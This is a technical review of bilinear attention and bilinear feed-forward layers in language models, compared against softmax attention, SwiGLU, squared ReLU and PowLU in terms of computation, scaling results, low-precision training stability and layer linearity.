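yᵢ = (qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ)ᵀM, where M = Σⱼ (kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ)vⱼᵀ

If queries, keys and values each have d numbers, M is a table with d² rows and d columns. It summarises all the keys and values and doesn't depend on the query. A language model can use only earlier tokens, so it keeps M as a running total and adds one term for each new token.

For a text of n tokens, softmax attention takes about 2n²d multiplications per head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side). The reordered calculation takes about 2nd³, which grows in proportion to n instead of n². The two counts are equal when n = d², or 16,384 tokens for d = 128. (Riggs gives 1,600, apparently by mistake.) For a text of one million tokens, the reordered calculation takes about 60 times fewer multiplications.

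The reordered version can also save memory when the model generates text, because it keeps only M, while softmax attention has to keep a key and a value for every earlier token. With d = 128, M has about 2.1 million numbers per head, as many as the keys and values of 8,192 tokens.

Before the model hides later tokens, the n-by-n table of attention weights for a whole text has rank at most d², because each weight is a dot product of two vectors with d² entries. The table for softmax attention can have rank n. This limit affects only texts longer than d² tokens, which are also the texts for which the reordered calculation takes less computation. In a model that hides later tokens, the limit appears as a fixed-size memory, because each head has to represent all earlier tokens with the d³ numbers in M.

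Bilinear attention also needs more weights. Ordinary attention has four matrices of equal size, which produce the queries, keys, values and final output. Bilinear attention has six, because it adds a second matrix for queries and a second for keys.

### Runs with 500 million parameters

In January 2026, Riggs reported the largest direct test so far. It used four models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of a SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layer with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs trained them on web text and counted how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

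The choice between SwiGLU and bilinear feed-forward layers made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention performed slightly worse, and the version with both replacements needed about 4% more batches than the standard model. These models keep RMSNorm and normalise their queries and keys, so they are activation-free but not fully polynomial.

A difference of 4% is hard to distinguish from chance. By the Chinchilla formula, 4% more data lowers the loss by about 0.01 at this model size and loss. Shazeer's repeated short runs had standard deviations of up to 0.010, and Riggs trained only one model of each kind.

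The comparison of attention layers also didn't control for parameters or time. Bilinear attention made the model about 10% larger. According to the formula, that extra size would lower the loss by about 0.014 at 500 million parameters, more than the 4% of extra batches would. With equal parameters, bilinear attention might therefore have needed closer to 10% more batches. Riggs tried to account for the difference in size by using another baseline, differential attention, which also has extra weights. Its developers had reported that it was more efficient than ordinary attention, but it did far worse than expected, possibly because of poor settings or a programming error, so it couldn't serve as a control.

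Softmax attention also ran much faster, because it had a program optimised for graphics processors and bilinear attention did not. Riggs treated every training step as equally fast, so the 4% measures the extra training data needed, not the extra time. Better software could close some of the speed gap, and for very long texts the reordered calculation could make bilinear attention faster than softmax.

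The results were much worse in Riggs's earlier experiments at about the size of GPT-2 small. Riggs doubts that the improvement at 500 million parameters means polynomial models catch up as they grow. The training code came from a project whose contributors had tuned it for speed on a softmax model the size of GPT-2 small, which gave the softmax model an unusual advantage at that size. Riggs did not retune the settings for either size, and doing so for the polynomial models could change the results at both.

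Allowing for these problems, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. This range is a more realistic summary of the experiment than the single figure of 4%.

### Where direct evidence stops

No larger pretraining run comparing bilinear layers with SwiGLU appears to have been published. Pearce and colleagues trained a 335-million-parameter bilinear model on 32 billion tokens, which shows that such a model can be trained, but they had no SwiGLU counterpart to measure the loss in accuracy against. TinyLlama is larger, but nearly all of its training used SwiGLU.

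There also seems to be no scaling law for bilinear layers, which is a curve fitted to results from models of several sizes. It would show whether the gap grows or shrinks with model size. Riggs's results at two sizes can't establish this trend, because the settings suited the standard model much better at one size than at the other.

A larger test of the bilinear feed-forward layer would be simple to design. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compares GEGLU with SwiGLU at 1.2 billion parameters by swapping the activation function and keeping the hidden width at 5,632, so parameters and computation stay the same. Removing the activation function would give an equally controlled test of a bilinear layer.

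Until someone runs such a test, evidence about larger models has to come from experiments on other activation functions.

### SwiGLU and squared ReLU up to 30 billion parameters

Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in six models. The models combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which also move information between tokens, and use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token. The largest has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion for each token. The models in each pair had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation.

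| Total parameters | Training tokens | Squared ReLU, training loss | SwiGLU, training loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.9946 | 1.9863 | 0.42% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 1.8648 | 1.8531 | 0.63% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.7573 | 1.7486 | 0.50% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 1.6849 | 1.6732 | 0.69% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.5772 | 1.5626 | 0.92% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.4682 | 1.4537 | 0.99% |

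SwiGLU was better at every model size, and its lead tended to grow with size. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that the 1% difference in the largest model is equivalent to 20–25% faster training. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, which leaves a net advantage of 15–20%.

Squared ReLU is a ReGLU gated layer whose two projections are the same, since max(0, l·x)² equals max(0, l·x)(l·x). The experiment therefore mainly compares multiplying two different projections with multiplying one projection by itself, although the gate also changes from ReLU to Swish. A bilinear layer also multiplies two different projections, so the result gives some reason to expect it to do well in large models. But both layers in the experiment have an activation function, so it didn't test a layer without one.

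SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU more than doubled in percentage terms between 1 and 30 billion parameters, so gaps measured in small models may not hold in larger ones. Its lead over a bilinear layer could also grow with size, or it could shrink.

Gundlach and colleagues found much less dependence on size, but in far smaller models. They compared a modern transformer with one that had older versions of four components, including GELU in place of SwiGLU, at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Loss fell with computation at almost the same rate in both. Together, the four newer components gave a gain of only a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate gains would predict 3.55. The benefit of an activation function therefore depends on the rest of the network, and so would the accuracy lost by removing it. Retuning a model around bilinear layers might recover some of that accuracy,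 as it seems to have done for image models.

### Quadratic growth and low-precision training

Like a bilinear layer, SwiGLU multiplies two projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, blame this growth for unstable training. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 saves time and memory but narrows the range of values they can represent. In one large 8-bit run with SwiGLU, the loss began to spike after about 76,200 steps, while a 16-bit SwiGLU run stayed stable.

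PowLU replaces the gate's growth for positive inputs with a function that levels off. For z above zero, the gate is

z^(3/(√z + 1))·σ(z)

This gives 5.3 at z = 10, where Swish gives 10, and 3.5 at z = 100, where Swish gives 100. After Jiang and colleagues switched the 8-bit run to PowLU, it trained without spikes. They switched partway through training, so the experiment doesn't compare two complete runs.

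A bilinear layer would probably be at least as vulnerable as SwiGLU to very large hidden values in 8-bit training. If the two projections are −100 and 100, SwiGLU with a gate input of −100 gives almost exactly zero, but a bilinear unit gives −10,000. SwiGLU grows quadratically only when the gate input is positive, while a bilinear layer does so for negative inputs too. Normalising the layer's input limits the largest possible output but doesn't prevent a few hidden values from being far larger than the rest. The risk is plausible but unmeasured, because none of the direct comparisons has tested a bilinear language model in 8-bit training.

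Limiting the growth seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In models that use 26 to 368 million parameters at a time, PowLU and SwiGLU reached nearly the same loss with the same amount of computation. In models with 124 billion total parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, PowLU scored higher than SwiGLU on 12 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) supports the same conclusion in much smaller models. It replaces Swish with a gate that does not keep growing for large positive inputs. Over three pairs of runs at each size, the change lowered the loss by 0.11% at 9 million parameters and raised it by 0.12% at 30 million.

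Large positive gate values therefore don't seem to explain SwiGLU's success. The finding suggests that the gate's exact shape is not critical, so other gate functions may also work. But unlike a bilinear layer, all of these gates suppress large negative inputs, which could explain the remaining gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU.

### How much nonlinearity trained models use

If many feed-forward layers compute nearly linear functions, changing their nonlinearity should have little effect. Balogh replaced one layer at a time with a linear map and found that the effect differed greatly between model families. In GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-160M, replacing any of the five layers tested raised perplexity by at least 8.6%, and the worst replacement more than doubled it.

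The need for nonlinearity also depended more on context than on the token. Balogh listed tokens for which the linear map did badly in one set of Wikipedia articles, then checked them in another. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.04. A developer therefore can't keep activation functions for certain tokens and remove them for the rest.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured how much of the variance in each layer's output the best linear map explains. In GPT-2, this ranged from 22% to 99.6% across layers. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but different layers were close to linear. How linear a layer becomes therefore depends on training as well as the activation function.

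A nearly linear layer may still be hard to replace with a bilinear layer, because a bilinear layer without biases has no linear terms. However, a nearly constant direction in its input can act as a bias. Pearce and colleagues report that leaving out biases did not harm their language models, so the missing linear terms may not matter much in practice.

Whipp also added 16 learned products to the linear map to test whether they could explain what it missed. Across 36 layers in three models, the products usually explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance. They still improved predictions considerably in a few early layers. Replacing the first layer of llama-160m, a small SwiGLU model, with a linear map raised perplexity by 76, and adding the products reduced the increase to 43.

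This is a much weaker test than it may seem, because a bilinear layer of normal width has thousands of products. In two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, the linear map explained only 4–7% of the variance, and the added products contributed almost nothing. But Pearce and colleagues converted the same model to bilinear layers with an increase of about 0.05 in loss. They kept all of the roughly 5,600 products in each layer and let the rest of the network adapt.
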